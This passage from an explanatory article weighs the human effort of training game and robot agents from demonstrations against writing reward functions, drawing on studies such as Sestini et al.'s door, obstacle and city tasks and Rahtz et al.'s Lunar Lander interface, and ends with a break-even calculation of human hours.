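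- **Obstacle route:** ride an elevator, press a button to create a bridge, shoot through a wall and reach the goal.
- **City:** follow a demonstrated path through an unfinished city, then cross a version that changes every two seconds.

They measured how closely an agent followed the demonstrator's path with the Fréchet distance. If one person walks along each path without turning back, this is the length of the shortest rope that could connect them the whole way. The results are averages over five training runs:

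| Task and method | Success | Success in changed level | Distance from demonstrated path | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, demonstrations | 95% | 96% | 6.8 | 0.02 hours |
| Door, simple reward | 91% | 90% | 8.4 | 5.00 hours |
| Door, tuned reward | 95% | 90% | 8.1 | 4.48 hours |
| Obstacle route, demonstrations | 90% | not tested | 7.7 | 0.06 hours |
| Obstacle route, simple reward | 0% | not tested | 28.1 | 18.18 hours |
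| Obstacle route, tuned reward | 92% | not tested | 9.5 | 13.56 hours |
| City, demonstrations | 81% | 78% | 46.1 | 0.22 hours |
| City, simple reward | 0% | 0% | 80.2 | 16.49 hours |
| City, tuned reward | 86% | 87% | 16.8 | 4.12 hours |

On the door task, imitation matched the tuned reward's success after 72 seconds of training, while the tuned reward took four and a half hours. Training can run unattended, so this difference does not show how much of a designer's time each method required. Sestini and colleagues do not report how many hours anyone spent demonstrating or writing the tuned reward. They say that tuning took many iterations and that a game designer could not have done it. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment did not measure either.

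Fast training saves people time when the first attempt fails. A designer who sees the effect of a correction within a minute or two can try many corrections in an afternoon. If each attempt took four and a half hours of training, the designer could try only one or two in a working day.

In the city, the agent with the tuned reward succeeded more often than the imitating agent, whose distance from the demonstrated path was nearly three times as large. The researchers nevertheless call the overall result "not very different". The intermediate goals in the tuned reward probably marked out much of the route. Someone who knows the route and can code it into a reward may therefore get closer to the desired behaviour than someone who demonstrates it by playing.

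Designers could use the tool without programming, but only because Electronic Arts had access to the game's internal data. The agent received its position relative to the goal, a list of relevant objects and a 3D map of what was nearby. An outsider who could see only the screen would need a method that learns from pixels, and probably more recordings.

The researchers also surveyed 16 professional designers from several studios about the tool. All but one had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The paper reports that 93.0% thought such agents could help them check their levels and 23.5% thought the method could completely replace scripted bots, though several of the percentages do not correspond to a whole number of people out of 16. One designer objected that "demonstrations take time" and that busy colleagues would therefore avoid the tool. The designer also thought that showing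 an agent how to recover from a mistake should not be a level designer's job.

The designers rated what mattered in a testing agent on a scale from 1 to 7. Exploring beyond the demonstrations scored highest, averaging 6.81, while replicating them exactly averaged 4.56. The designers wanted to find problems they had not thought of, which they could hardly demonstrate. The survey shows interest in the tool, but not that demonstrating is easier than writing a reward, because the designers did not write any rewards for comparison.

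### What robot users found tiring

Robotics researchers have asked people directly about the effort of training a robot. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people train a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a box and staying low. With one system, each person gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred.

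Participants thought the robot did the task better after the mixed training and preferred that system for future use. But they did not rate it significantly easier, even though several had struggled to steer the arm. One reason was that the software took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, so participants waited around 11 minutes for 15 questions. An earlier report on the work, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), puts the human time needed to train the arm at about 30 minutes.

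The demonstrations would also have needed correcting. In several cases, the reward inferred from five demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding the box. When the researchers moved the box closer to the robot, the arm did not try to reach the goal.

Comparisons can be much less physically demanding than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared 12 people who answered questions about a simulated arm with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided a real arm by hand. Average ratings of physical demand were 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload scores were 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7.

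These results apply only partly to games. Pressing keys takes little strength, so comparisons lose most of their physical advantage over demonstrations, but awkward controls are still a problem in some games.

### Demonstrating by choosing between policies

Lunar Lander has only a few controls, but the spacecraft is hard to fly. A player has to tilt it to move sideways, and it is easy to tilt too far. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, let users build easier controls first and then demonstrate with those:

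1. The user watches recordings of random play and labels around 400 frames according to whether they show a useful state, such as the craft being level and almost still.
2. A classifier learns to recognise that state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to reach it, using the classifier's output as the reward.
3. The user repeats this, drawing on recordings of the new policies, to get one policy each for steadying the craft, moving left, moving right and dropping with the engines off.
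4. To demonstrate a landing, the user watches short previews of what each policy would do next and picks the best. The game continues from the end of that preview, and the user picks again.

Each time the user chooses one preview over the others, the choice also provides a comparison. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained a new policy on the reward model's output. They had tried behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations, but the clones' play was often much worse than the play in the demonstrations.

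Defining the four policies took about an hour, and the user could then land in 80% of demonstrations. Eight demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes, trained an agent that landed successfully more than 90% of the time. With 15 minutes of human time, Christiano and colleagues' method worked in one of three runs, and DAgger often crashed or missed the landing area. The 15 minutes for the new interface exclude the hour spent defining the policies, so it took about five times as much human time in total. That hour would be more worthwhile if the same four policies could serve for many behaviours.

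The user does not have to write a reward or fly the spacecraft, but the game must be able to preview several futures and continue from the chosen one. A developer can usually arrange this, but an ordinary player cannot.

### What people cannot readily show

Better controls do not help when nobody knows what good play looks like, as with superhuman Go or an undiscovered exploit. People also cannot operate some controls by hand, such as those for steering forty units at once. Letting demonstrators choose from a menu of trained policies, as in Rahtz and colleagues' interface, may solve part of this problem, but they can then demonstrate only behaviour that some sequence of those policies produces.

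A player can easily demonstrate a rare event once it happens, but may have to wait a long time for it. If a situation comes up once in 50 games and each game lasts ten minutes, collecting ten examples takes about 83 hours. A developer can avoid most of this wait by starting the game from a saved moment just before the event. A reward could cover the same event with one line of code, although the agent would still have to encounter it during training.

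It is also hard to demonstrate that an agent must never do something. If a racing driver never hits a spectator, an observer can't tell whether hitting spectators is forbidden or the chance never arose. Under Cuellar and colleagues' 5% test, if random placement obeys a rule half the time, five objects that all obey it are enough evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If random placement breaks the rule only once in a hundred times, the demonstrator has to obey it 299 times before the probability falls below 5%. A designer can quickly write a penalty for hitting spectators, provided the game can detect the collision.

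People may also not want an agent to behave as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which drivers wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. Recordings of their own driving would be easy to make, but a car trained on them would drive more aggressively than they wanted.

### A break-even calculation

How much play someone can record before writing rewards would take less time depends partly on how many behaviours they want. Suppose a game has no usable score, and an engineer needs 16 hours to connect it to a learning algorithm and make it report the events that rewards will use. Each reward then takes two hours to write, as the one for OpenAI's backflip did, and three hours to debug. A recorder takes eight hours to set up, and each hour of recorded play takes an hour and a half of human time, including sorting and corrections. These numbers are guesses, except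 for the two hours for the backflip.

For n behaviours with h hours of recorded play each, the total human time is

rewards: 16 + 5n

demonstrations: 8 + 1.5nh

For one behaviour, the reward takes 21 hours, the same total time as demonstrations that require about 8.7 hours of play. For twenty behaviours, rewards take 116 hours in total, and the break-even point falls to 3.6 hours of play per behaviour because the extra time needed to set up the reward is divided among more behaviours.

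Twenty rewards for the same game may also share most of their code. If each one after the first takes only an hour, the break-even point falls further. It falls again if a language model writes and debugs the rewards, and a person spends half an hour on each one describing the behaviour and checking the result:

| Case | Human time for rewards | Break-even play per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 21 hours | 8.7 hours |
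| Twenty, each reward written separately | 116 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Twenty, with shared code | 40 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Twenty, written by a language model | 26 hours | 36 minutes |

These figures measure hours, not money. If an engineer's hour costs twice as much as a player's, and the player does the sorting and correcting as well as the playing, every break-even point doubles. If the game already has a score that ranks the behaviour correctly, the reward takes no time to write, so demonstrations can save much less time. The calculation also assumes that both methods eventually work. If the goal is to play like a cautious beginner, the engineer might spend the five hours on a reward and still have a paddle that moves like a slow expert.

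Some methods need far less play than any of these limits. Abbeel and Ng's method used two minutes for each driving style. Others need far more. Video PreTraining used about 2,000 hours of contractors' play, though a collection that large can serve many behaviours. Recordings too short to train a good clone can still save time, and in the Atari experiments they typically halved the time needed for judging. Because the play required ranges from minutes to thousands of hours, whether demonstrations are easier to supply than a reward depends much more on the method than on whether the reward takes two hours or ten to write.
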